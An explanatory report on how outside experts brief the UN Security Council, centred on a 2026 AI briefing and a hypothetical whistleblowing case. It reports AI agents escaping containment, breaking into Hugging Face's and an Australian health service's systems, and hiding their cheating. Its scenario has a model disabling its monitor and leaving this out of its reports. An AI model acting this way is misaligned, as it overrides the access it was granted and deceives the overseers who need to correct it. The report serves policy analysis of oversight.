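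France also had to explain why a technology developed by private companies was a matter for the Council. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. That argument works well for misuse by terrorists or hostile states, which the Council has dealt with for decades. It fits the accidents of that summer less well, because nobody had told the agents to break into those systems. To cover such accidents, France needed to argue more broadly that a system outside its developers' control could itself threaten international security.

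Four outsiders opened the meeting. Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had come to New York. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined by video. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems in July.

Bengio is co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) give his title correctly, but The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), published the day before the meeting, called him vice-chair. This position gave him a link to the UN that neither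 Clark nor Zeng had claimed in 2023.

No Chinese company spoke. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported on the day of the meeting that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been invited to make statements, though it was unclear whether they would attend. The French official quoted by The Brussels Times had listed only four speakers, and Xinhua's Chinese-language report names the same four. The evidence that the two companies were invited is therefore weaker than the evidence that they did not speak.

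The panel was therefore less balanced than Britain's in 2023. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026) also notes that no European developer of comparable models and no EU institution spoke, although the EU already has legal rules for the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. So members could not directly compare the executives' proposals with a law that regulators were already trying to apply.

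### Bengio asks for licences and liability

Bengio began by telling members that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, Stanciuc reports. He added that these actions would have been crimes if a human had committed them. According to Xinhua, he named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems.

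He asked states to agree on a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, a company could treat a break-in during a test as an internal fault that it need not report. Shared reporting would let a government learn from an accident abroad before the same fault appeared at home.

Bengio also wanted the law to require independent evaluations, require official authorisation for the most advanced systems, and hold developers liable for harm. Governments can learn from an evaluation what a system can do. A licensing authority could refuse permission, and liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent harm. He also called for international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

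Bengio told members that the race among AI companies "is not a law of nature" and resulted from the companies' own choices. He rejected the explanation, which companies often give, that they move fast because of their competitors. He argued that they had said they would slow down if they could, and that they were able to.

### What the company heads asked for

Altman agreed that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, monitored and consistent with human intentions. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He denied that competition had trapped OpenAI, saying the company had already slowed some of its work and could do so again.

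He wanted common international standards for measuring what frontier AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and accurate, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could share newly discovered weaknesses. A power company, for example, could repair a weakness before it led to an accident, while the details were still confidential.

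Amodei presented three kinds of cooperation, beginning with the one he thought easiest. States could first make narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They could then develop ways to assess frontier AI systems and verify that others were keeping their commitments. Finally, they could adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying each other of incidents significant to global security.

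The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop biological weapons by any method, but it has no inspection system, so the first of these, a new promise about AI, would add little without the verification that Amodei put second. He offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like that of a food inspector. FrenchWeb asks who would appoint these inspectors, what information they would see and who could enforce their conclusions.

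Delangue spoke as the head of a company that had suffered one of the accidents. He said the July attack showed the need for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Investigators can use a trace to work out how an agent got past a safeguard, which a short notice from the developer may not explain.

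He was also more critical of alarming language than the other speakers. He warned that science-fiction images and descriptions of AI as if it were human could increase public fear, and he did not want them to drive decisions. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders, a few companies and everyone else, or a few countries and the rest of the world. He recommended open-source tools to spread both capability and control.

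| Speaker | Incident reporting | Checks on companies | Other main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Independent evaluations, licences and legal liability | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Rapid reporting and classification | Common standards for capabilities, risks and safeguards | Secure channels for sharing weaknesses and threats |
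| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Outside evaluators, common tests and verification between states | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Stronger disclosure standards, with full agent traces | More openness about increasingly capable systems | Wider use of open-source tools |

All four wanted better incident reporting, but their proposals differed. Amodei's would cover only incidents significant to global security, which could exclude the small accidents from which engineers learn most. The full traces Delangue wanted could expose trade secrets or show attackers how a break-in worked. Any scheme would first need the common definition Bengio proposed, since states cannot compare reports unless companies count the same events. In Xinhua's summary of the proposals, none of the speakers named an office to receive the reports.

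The scientist and the two developers disagreed more about who should make the final decision. Altman's rule that a company should not build a system without strong evidence of its safety resembles the idea behind a licence, but if the company judges the evidence itself, the rule is only a promise. Bengio proposed that a public authority judge it. Amodei's proposal falls in between, because outside evaluators would see the evidence but might have no power to stop the work.

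Independent scientists have also given the Council different advice. In 2024 LeCun, whose independence was open to question, recommended open models, and in 2025 Choi was more concerned with access to AI than with control of it. Delangue, an executive, was closer to LeCun on open models than to the other company heads. A delegation that wants "the scientific view" of AI therefore has to check whether a scientist is addressing access or control.

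### Commercial interests and inside knowledge

Company heads have commercial reasons to influence what the Council hears. A warning that a product could endanger humanity also advertises how powerful it is. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it.

Regulation can also help the companies that are already ahead, because a large developer can afford expensive tests more easily than a new competitor. Altman seemed aware of this objection, since he said that common standards must not strengthen the position of established companies. Delangue's advice also suited his own business, Hugging Face, which depends on developers sharing models and would probably gain from wider use of open-source tools. Amodei told the Council about a molecular machine that Anthropic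 had announced, which he said might have uses in gene therapy. The example illustrated the benefits of AI and was also good publicity for Anthropic.

Promises made to the Council are hard to check. Lecourrier.vn's *IA : les patrons d’Anthropic et OpenAI appellent à la vigilance* (2026) reports that Amodei promised to slow Anthropic's development unilaterally. The same site had recently reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were launching new models during the debate about slowing down. The two reports are compatible, because a company can release a finished model while slowing work on the next one. But diplomats would need to know which work had slowed, and by how much, before they could rely on the promise.

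Self-interest does not fully explain what the executives said. Altman and Amodei asked for international controls that their own government opposed, and Amodei in particular had something to lose. On 12 September he had published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg reports that President Donald Trump then called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", singled out Amodei and mentioned his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

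The best argument for inviting company heads is that they know things the Council cannot easily learn elsewhere. A developer has its own test results, records of failed safeguards and unreleased models. Barrot's remark about unknown incidents supports this, because a foreign minister cannot ask about an accident that nobody has disclosed.

Outsiders have some of the evidence, however. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from its own data and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The UN's scientific panel published an account as the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Victims, scientists and governments can thus check some of what a developer reports about an accident outside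 its own network, but they need the company's cooperation to check a dangerous result from an internal test.

Company testimony deserves the most weight when it is specific and damaging to the company, such as an admission that its own models broke into another organisation's systems. It deserves less when an executive recommends a form of regulation, because other people understand regulation too and do not have the same financial stake.

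Independent experts can also have interests to declare. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer designs for AI, so his request for safe-by-design methods overlaps with its work. This is a much smaller conflict than owning part of a leading AI company, but members should still know about it.

Rule 39 does not require briefers to disclose financial interests. France's main protection was its choice of panel, which included an academic, two developers and the head of a company that one of those developers' systems had attacked. A future sponsor could also ask each company beforehand for the relevant test results or agent traces and have an independent specialist examine them. If a company refused, the sponsor could tell the other members.

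### How the permanent members answered

The United States had rejected the executives' main request before they made it. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". At the Council the next day, Kratsios said concerns about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits.

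Kratsios warned that dialogue in the Council and other forums "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", though he did not object to the Council discussing AI. The United States would therefore probably veto a resolution creating an AI regulator, but it has not ruled out hearing experts or exchanging information. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents among the developments of that period. The United States may thus find incident reporting, which all four speakers wanted, easier to accept between two governments than through the UN.

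China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation and equal attention to development and security, and insisted that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" that would force others to take sides, and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He recommended promoting open-source models, the approach associated with Chinese developers. This was close to the advice of Delangue, who was speaking for a company, whereas Fu was defending national choice.

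The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) says that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, takes a different position from Trump, who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". But when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called before the General Assembly for binding safety measures for advanced AI, neither China nor the United States supported the call.

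Russia agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. If applied strictly, those terms would give companies and independent scientists only a small part in the talks and let any government hold up a decision. Russia was less dismissive of the danger than it had been in 2023, but its position still left little room for international supervision.

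Britain responded most warmly to the executives. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the company heads were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not prevent disaster by themselves, and he agreed. He concluded that governments should take more control. He argued that they could not subcontract their first duty, protecting citizens, to private companies, and that they needed to see what developers were doing. Britain had started the Council's formal work on AI, but Miliband looked to the G20, a group of major economies, for standards. He promised to put a single set of global safety standards at the centre of its discussions when Britain chairs it in 2027.

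France went furthest in asking for common rules. Barrot said that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He compared AI to atomic energy and urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism to govern the technology. His request was to UN member states in general and does not require the Council to become a regulator. On 9 November France followed this outside the Council with a declaration on safe advanced AI, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

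These positions limit what a technical briefer can realistically request. The United States would oppose a binding licensing system, and Russia probably would too. A common form for reporting incidents, or a list of officials to contact after one, would require much less of governments and could start as voluntary. Neither would stop a reckless company, but they might give others an earlier warning.

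### Elected members and a group of experts

Several elected members looked for a Council role that did not depend on a global regulator. Greece thought the Council should examine AI's consequences for peace and security and leave technical rules to the bodies responsible for them. It was especially concerned about human responsibility for military decisions and AI in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Denmark wanted global governance and regulation of large technology companies. Liberia's ambassador warned that hesitation could lead to catastrophe.

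Latvia made the most practical suggestion, an informal group of experts to help the Council study AI in more depth. It resembled the working group Zeng had requested in 2023 and the informal group on climate and security that members have had since 2020. Scientists could use such a group to explain an incident over several meetings and answer technical questions, which a single speech in the chamber rarely allows. Its usefulness would depend on which states attended and whether companies gave it evidence. Members returned to AI in an open debate on 24 November 2026, during Latvia's Council presidency.

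## What has followed when outsiders briefed the Council

The AI meetings of 2023 to 2025 produced no Council text. On other subjects, the Council has sometimes adopted a resolution within months of an Arria-formula meeting, and in 2004 it took up the war in Darfur the day after one. These cases are the best evidence that testimony can change what the Council does, but most also have another explanation, because the governments that invited the speakers were often already working towards a decision.

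### From an Arria-formula meeting to a resolution

Security Council Report names three Arria-formula meetings that helped prepare the way for a resolution on the same subject:

| Subject | Conveners | Arria-formula meeting | Resolution | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist financing | Australia, France, Indonesia, Peru and Tunisia | 31 January 2019 | 2462, on 28 March 2019 | 56 days |
| Conflict in Africa | Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia, South Africa and the African Union | 19 October 2018 | 2457, on 27 February 2019 | 131 days |
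| Persons with disabilities in armed conflict | Poland | 3 December 2018 | 2475, on 20 June 2019 | 199 days |

Even the quickest of these took eight weeks, and the Council already knew its subject well, having been building its counter-terrorism work since 2001. None of the three meetings was about a sudden emergency.

The timing suggests that the conveners had planned much of this, since members know months ahead when they will hold the presidency. The Council adopted the resolution on Africa in February 2019, when Equatorial Guinea presided, and the one on terrorist financing in March, when France did. Each country had helped convene the Arria-formula meeting on that subject. Poland did not preside until August, and its resolution took the longest of the three. Senegal planned in the same way in 2016, when it convened a meeting on water and security in April to prepare for an open debate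 during its presidency in November.

The speakers at these meetings may still have improved the wording of a resolution or won over a hesitant delegation. But they did not have to persuade the Council to take an interest, because a member with a meeting scheduled in the chamber had already decided to pursue the subject. An expert who receives such an invitation should ask whether the sponsor plans to propose a text and, if so, when it will circulate the first draft.

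### Darfur, May 2004

Fighting broke out in the Darfur region of western Sudan in February 2003. By early 2004 there were reports of systematic crimes against civilians by the Sudanese government and its allied militia, the Janjaweed, but the Council was slow to respond. Jarvis (2024) recounts in *Informal Practices and the Future of Mass Atrocity Prevention* that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and Human Rights Watch suggested an Arria-formula meeting to Germany, which convened it on 24 May 2004.

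Both organisations had staff or researchers with direct knowledge of the region. MSF described excessive death and malnutrition among displaced people who depended entirely on aid, and said relief efforts were far too small. Human Rights Watch told members that the Council bore "a special responsibility" because of the scale and gravity of the crimes.

The next day the Council added Darfur to its agenda without objection and issued a presidential statement that referred to reports of large-scale human rights violations. It later created a commission of inquiry under resolution 1564, and in 2005 it referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Jarvis considers the organisations' evidence critical in getting Darfur onto the agenda. Security Council Report says, slightly more cautiously, that the meeting helped.

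The cautious wording fits the timing better. Fifteen governments would have struggled to draft and agree on a statement overnight, so the drafting had probably begun before the organisations spoke. Their evidence may have sped up the decision or made it embarrassing to object. That would still be an achievement, and Darfur remains the strongest case of outsiders influencing the Council. But the violence had already lasted fifteen months by then, and it continued after the Council put Darfur on its agenda.

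### Ebola, September 2014

Ten years later, on 18 September 2014, MSF spoke at a formal Council meeting. Jackson Niamah, a Liberian health worker at an MSF treatment centre in Monrovia, told members by video about sick people begging for help at the gates of centres that had no room for them. The Council then adopted resolution 2177 the same day, calling the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The timing alone does not show that his testimony persuaded the members.

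Governments had settled the matter before Niamah appeared. More than 130 states, a record at the time and most of the UN's members, had co-sponsored the resolution by putting their names to the draft before the vote. The United States, which held the Council presidency, had called the meeting and led the work on the resolution. Two days before the meeting, President Barack Obama had announced that about 3,000 American troops would go to West Africa to help. The World Health Organization had declared an international health emergency on 8 August.

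MSF had more opportunity to influence governments earlier in the month. On 2 September its international president, Joanne Liu, told UN member states in New York that the world was losing the fight against Ebola, and asked them to send civilian and military teams trained to deal with biological hazards. The American announcement came two weeks later. Her speech may not have caused it, since deaths were rising quickly and others were giving similar warnings. But governments were still deciding what to do when she spoke, whereas by 18 September the resolution was ready for adoption.

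Niamah's testimony probably served instead to explain to the public, from experience, why the resolution was needed. This may have helped governments defend the cost of acting on it. An expert who wants to influence the text itself has to reach the people drafting it, usually by sending them evidence and proposed wording well before the meeting.

### The York St John University study

Samuel Jarvis, a lecturer in international relations at York St John University, studied what Arria-formula meetings contribute to preventing mass atrocities. The study uses practice theory, which explains institutions through what diplomats habitually do and how they gradually change those habits. Jarvis analysed participants' remarks at 16 Arria-formula meetings about protecting people from atrocities, and examined three cases between 2004 and 2022.

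Each case illustrates one function of the meetings. North Korea shows how members can discuss human rights when the Council is deadlocked, Darfur shows how non-governmental organisations can share what they know, and Myanmar shows how elected members and states outside the Council can play a larger part. Jarvis found that elected members convened a meeting together, without a permanent member, only twice between 1992 and 2010 but 41 times since.

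In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry reported that the North Korean government had committed crimes against humanity. It also criticised China for sending back people who had fled North Korea. China wanted only the Human Rights Council in Geneva to deal with the report, but Australia, France and the United States brought the commission before Security Council members at an Arria-formula meeting that April. On 22 December the Security Council added the situation in North Korea to its agenda as an item separate from the country's nuclear weapons.

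That was a clear success in setting the agenda, and it took eight months. But the regular formal meetings on the subject stopped after 2017, as it became harder to find nine votes for them. By March 2023, Albania and the United States were using an Arria-formula meeting again. Jarvis thinks members' positions had, if anything, hardened.

In 2019 Germany, Kuwait and Peru convened the first Arria-formula meeting on accountability for atrocities in Myanmar, where violence had driven about 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Until then, members had discussed the refugees' return under "any other business", with little room to talk about who was responsible. Myanmar refused to take part and complained in writing to the Council president. In December 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2669, which demanded an end to the violence.

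Jarvis attributes the resolution to pressure that built up over successive Arria-formula meetings. This is the least convincing part of the study, because Myanmar's army had seized power in February 2021 and the country had fallen into a much wider civil war. The coup gave the Council a new reason to act, regardless of what members had heard in 2019. The resolution was also limited, and Ireland, then a Council member, criticised it for not recognising the importance of investigating the crimes.

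The study's general conclusion is more persuasive than its account of that resolution. It finds that Arria-formula meetings have worked best for setting the agenda and much less well for getting a divided Council to take preventive action. The Council's record on Syria supports this. Coni-Zimmer and Peez (2019), in *Discover the Security Council's Informal Tool for Crisis Management*, counted 18 Arria-formula meetings on Syria between 2011 and mid-2019. Over the same years, Russian or Chinese vetoes defeated twelve resolutions. Council members had plenty of information but disagreed about what to do with it.

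Arria-formula meetings are best suited to bringing new subjects to the Council, and this is already partly done for AI, which the Council has discussed at several formal meetings. Members still disagree about whether the UN should regulate AI and whether the Council should be involved, and informal meetings have rarely resolved disagreements of this kind. AI experts would have better prospects at a meeting about a particular incident that the Council had not yet taken up.

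### Why success stories cannot show cause

Jarvis chose each case because it was a clear example of a meeting that had influenced the Council's work. That is a reasonable way to study how such influence operates, but not how often it occurs. Security Council Report's examples have the same limitation. Its yearly counts add up to about 290 Arria-formula meetings by the end of 2020, and in its account of the format it links three of them to later resolutions and one, on Darfur, to a new agenda item. The case for the meetings' influence therefore rests on very few of them. Four in 290 is not a success rate, however, because the four were illustrations and a full search might find more.

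Sponsors also do not choose subjects at random. A government that expects to get a resolution in March might hold an Arria-formula meeting in January to prepare for it. The resolution would follow the meeting, but it might have passed anyway. The meetings on terrorist financing and on conflict in Africa seem to fit this pattern.

The selection can also work the other way. Members turned to Arria-formula meetings on Syria because they could not get agreement in the Council, so a resolution was already unlikely. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the testimony was worthless from the vetoes that followed, or that it was decisive from the 2019 resolutions.

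Drafts would provide better evidence. If a fact or proposal that only the speaker had supplied first appeared in a draft after the meeting, the speaker probably had some influence. Researchers could also ask the diplomats who wrote the text, or compare subjects that had a meeting with similar ones that did not. The Darfur statement comes closest to showing influence of this kind, because it mentioned the kind of violations the organisations had described, but other people had been reporting them too. Experts can make their own influence easier to trace by proposing a specific measure in writing. They will then know whether it was adopted, and if it was removed, they may learn who removed it by staying in touch with the sponsor.

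### Technology: 23 meetings and one text

Security Council Report counted 23 technology meetings, but only about eight could have produced a text, because the rest were Arria-formula meetings. By March 2026, the presidential statement of October 2024 was still the only one on technology itself. That is a poor record, though better than the total of 23 suggests.

Estonia tried to get a Council statement on cybersecurity in 2021, after the Council's first open debate on the subject that June. It drafted a text expressing concern about the malicious use of information technology and consulted the other members individually. Most supported its aims, but members disagreed about how international law applies to what states do in cyberspace, and some worried that a Council text would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly, so Estonia gave up. More expert briefings probably would not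 have saved the draft, because members agreed on the technical facts but disagreed about the law and which UN body should act.

The meetings may have gradually added to what members know. In the 2021 debate, governments mostly repeated positions they had taken in the General Assembly. At the next open debate on cyber threats, in June 2024, many described actual incidents, including ransomware attacks on health care, and discussed what these meant for sanctions and peacekeeping. Technical experts had briefed members several times by then, but attacks had also become more common and more damaging, and diplomats could have learned about them from the news.

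### How members negotiated the October 2024 statement

Switzerland prepared for its statement much as France and Equatorial Guinea had prepared for their resolutions. On 17 May 2024, it convened an Arria-formula meeting on the potential of science for peace and security. On 26 August, when Council members visited Geneva, it arranged three sessions on science and emerging risks. It used its October presidency to hold a formal briefing and propose a text. The Council adopted the statement on 21 October, 157 days after the Arria-formula meeting.

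Security Council Report's *Briefing on “Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments”* (2024) describes how Council members negotiated a statement. Switzerland circulated its first draft on 4 October, and members discussed it once in person and then by email. They generally liked the idea of a short statement, but some were wary of any wording that would require the UN to act. Members broke silence three times, meaning they objected before the deadline for a draft to pass automatically. A revised draft went through on the day of the Council meeting.

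A paragraph in the first draft invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances in the UN's work on preventing and analysing conflicts, to cover them in reports on countries before the Council, and to brief the Council on the subject every year. It was removed at one member's request. Early versions also referred to humanitarian law, human rights law and the ethical use of science, but these references were also removed at one member's request. Security Council Report does not name the countries.

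Members also removed references to expert advice and partnerships with scientists, both meant to give the Council evidence. The early drafts included the need to "anticipate" the effects of scientific developments as well as take them into account, but the final commitment is only to take them into account. Other members got additions. Several wanted more about sharing technology with poorer countries, and one wanted the statement to acknowledge the General Assembly's work.

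In the final text, *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the UN Security Council recognises that advances in several scientific fields may combine to produce an "unprecedented acceleration in capabilities". It promises to take such advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate, and in line with its mandate". The statement does not mention AI, sets no date for a briefing and assigns nobody to prepare one. It encourages the use of science and "strategic foresight", but mostly as a general aim for the UN.

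This statement shows little sign of the invited speakers' influence. The United Nations (2024) reported that four experts addressed the Council on the morning of 21 October, on subjects including quantum technology and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). Switzerland had also wanted the meeting to concentrate on neurotechnology, which connects the brain to machines, and had planned to invite two researchers in the field, but the statement does not mention neurotechnology either. Members had already been negotiating the statement for 17 days when the experts spoke, and they adopted it unanimously that afternoon.

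The earlier meetings in May and August could have had more influence, because Switzerland had not yet circulated a draft. But an expert who persuaded the Swiss diplomats then could still have lost the argument in October. When all fifteen members must agree, a cautious government is more likely to object to a request for an annual report than to a general statement about the importance of science.

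Security Council Report compares technology with small arms, such as rifles and pistols, on which the Council also made slow progress. The Council first debated small arms in 1999 and had adopted six presidential statements on them by 2007, but it didn't adopt a general resolution until 2013. If AI followed the same timetable from its first formal meeting in 2023, a resolution would come in 2037. During those years the Council was already imposing arms embargoes and including disarmament in the work of peacekeeping missions, so a general resolution on small arms was not the only useful result.

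### Texts and groups since 2025

The joint statement on AI by Slovenia and three other members in December 2025 is not included in the count because it was not a Council text. The Stimson Center points out that it also avoids taking positions on how to govern AI. Its signatories promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's responsibilities. All fifteen members had made a similar promise about science in general.

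The Council has more readily accepted language on technology in texts about other subjects. In 2021 it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping. On 11 September 2026 members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, the first in five years, at a meeting whose subjects included militants' use of AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that day that earlier talks had been tense over references to particular groups and new wording on technology. For an expert, adding a sentence to a text the Council already intends to adopt may be a more realistic aim than a separate statement on AI, although technical wording can evidently cause disagreement there too.

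A new informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) in its coverage of the Council's debate on 24 November. Yi Zeng had asked the Council to consider a working group on AI at its July 2023 session. Of all the requests outside speakers have made at the Council's AI meetings, his most closely resembles something members later did.

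Zeng's speech may have contributed to the idea, but it was probably not the main source. Security Council Report had recommended a group with almost the same name in March 2026, and Latvia called for one in September. Council members had also had a similar group on the protection of civilians since 2009. Governments did not need a Council briefer to tell them AI was important, because they were hearing so much about it elsewhere. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022.

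This proposal may have succeeded where a modest annual briefing had failed because of how informal expert groups begin. Security Council Report explained in its recommendation that one or more members can start such a group without a resolution, a presidential statement or the agreement of all fifteen. States take part voluntarily, and the chairs can circulate a summary without anyone else's approval. The organisation suggested that the group should hear from UN bodies, civil society and companies, and that it could meet after a serious incident as well as on a regular schedule. It did not propose that the group negotiate texts, so the Council would still have to agree to anything the experts persuaded the group to support.

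## Could these channels carry a warning of an AI crisis in time?

Suppose a researcher at an American AI company is testing an unreleased model. In several tests the model switches off the software that monitors it and leaves this out of its reports to the researcher. Managers say they have the problem under control and keep using the model for the company's own research. The researcher disagrees and thinks the model could soon do serious damage elsewhere. Nobody outside the company, including the American government, knows about the problem.

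No known case matches this one, so any timetable for bringing it to the Security Council is an estimate. A reasonable guess is one to two weeks if nearly everything goes well, and two and a half to five months if it does not. Most of that time would pass before any Council member called a meeting.

### How quickly members met after four earlier incidents

| Incident | When it happened | Who raised it | When members met | Delay |
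|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding pagers and other devices in Lebanon | 17–18 September 2024 | Lebanon, by letter on 19 September | Public meeting, 20 September 2024 | 2–3 days |
| Drones over Poland | Night of 9–10 September 2025 | Poland, by letter on 10 September | Emergency briefing, 12 September 2025 | 2–3 days |
| Cyberattack on Georgia | October 2019 | Georgia, by letter on 21 February 2020 | Closed discussion, 5 March 2020 | More than four months |
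| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | July 2026 | France, during its presidency | Ministerial briefing, 23 September 2026 | 54–84 days |

Unlike the researcher, Lebanon and Poland could point to a visible event and ask for a meeting themselves. In Lebanon's case, the Middle East was also a long-standing item on the Council's agenda, so Algeria could request a briefing without proposing a new subject.

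Georgia's experience is a closer match, because the attack was on computer systems and the evidence needed interpretation. The attack hit government institutions, courts, media outlets and companies in October 2019, but Georgia did not write to the Council until the following February. According to Security Council Report, it did not formally request a meeting but approached some members informally. They considered an open briefing but settled for a closed discussion under "any other business", because of the scale of the attack and some reservations about meeting in public. Estonia, Britain and the United States, which had convened the discussion, told reporters afterwards that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia said there was no evidence. Only 13 days passed between the letter and the discussion, roughly a tenth of the time between the attack and the discussion.

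In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents acted outside their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Both companies are based in the United States, so no government had an obvious complaint against another. France scheduled its briefing for a week when ministers would be in New York, which gave the speakers a better audience but probably added to the delay. The agents had been active for five days. Stopping the intrusion was a job for engineers, so Council members could not have done it even if they had met as quickly as they did over Lebanon.

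Governments can also be slow to learn about an incident. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident on 23 September, at least 85 days after it happened. Australia may have known earlier, but other governments could hardly have raised the matter before the disclosure.

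### Checking the evidence

The researcher should first look for an innocent explanation. A fault in the monitoring software could produce the same result, as could a badly written test that included an instruction to turn the software off. A second person with authorised access should repeat the test, preferably someone who doubts the finding.

The researcher should then write a short account that separates what happened in the tests from what the results suggest about the danger, and that lists the evidence other teams hold. Ian Henderson's case about Douma was weaker because he had seen only part of the investigation. Similarly, a researcher on one team might not know that another team had already repaired the fault or moved the model to an isolated network.

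Governments will probably dispute the evidence anyway. Russia has argued that until states can reliably identify who is behind a cyberattack, discussing one in the Council "may turn into another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". In the researcher's case, everyone would know whose model it was, but governments would argue about whether it would behave the same way outside a test and how much harm it could do. The company would hold nearly all the evidence on both points, so a sponsor would need confirmation from someone the company does not employ. An outside evaluator that already has access to the model would be ideal, provided the researcher has permission to contact it.

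Managers should also get a real chance to respond. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic could remind them that their own chief executive asked the Council for better incident reporting in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Council members that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Reuters reported. After such a reminder, a manager could still disagree but would find it awkward to treat an internal report as disloyal.

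### Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

Before showing anyone a document, the researcher should consult a lawyer who does not work for the company. Employment contracts, trade secrets law and export controls may all limit what an employee can give to a foreign government. For an American, that includes fourteen of the Council's fifteen members.

Legal protection for whistleblowers often depends on who receives the information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2025, protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with the relevant authority inside the company. American trade secrets law protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an attorney or to federal, state or local officials. Neither law mentions foreign ambassadors, so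 a researcher who went straight to a Council member might have no protection.

It is therefore safest to use the company's internal procedure first, then go to the authorities that the law names, and only then approach a possible sponsor. The sponsor can use a description of the danger, the number of tests and the name of an official who has the full evidence to decide whether to call a meeting. It does not need the model's code or anything else that would let someone reproduce the behaviour. A brief description would also do less harm if it leaked.

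People can lose their jobs even when they disclose information carefully. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

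The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

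Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the relevant messages and policies, but either account gives other insiders reason to be cautious. If OpenAI is right, safety researchers can lose their jobs over how they handle information, even if they mean well. If the researchers are right, even talking to an outside evaluator can be risky, and an employer is likely to be far more suspicious of a foreign diplomat. Council members have promised to reduce the risk of reprisals against people who brief them, but that would not stop a private company from firing someone.

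The researcher could let an independent scientist or a former employee present the warning instead. This gives only partial anonymity, because the company may know that very few people had access to the tests. It also weakens the testimony, since the speaker may be unable to answer detailed questions.

### Finding a sponsor as the membership changes

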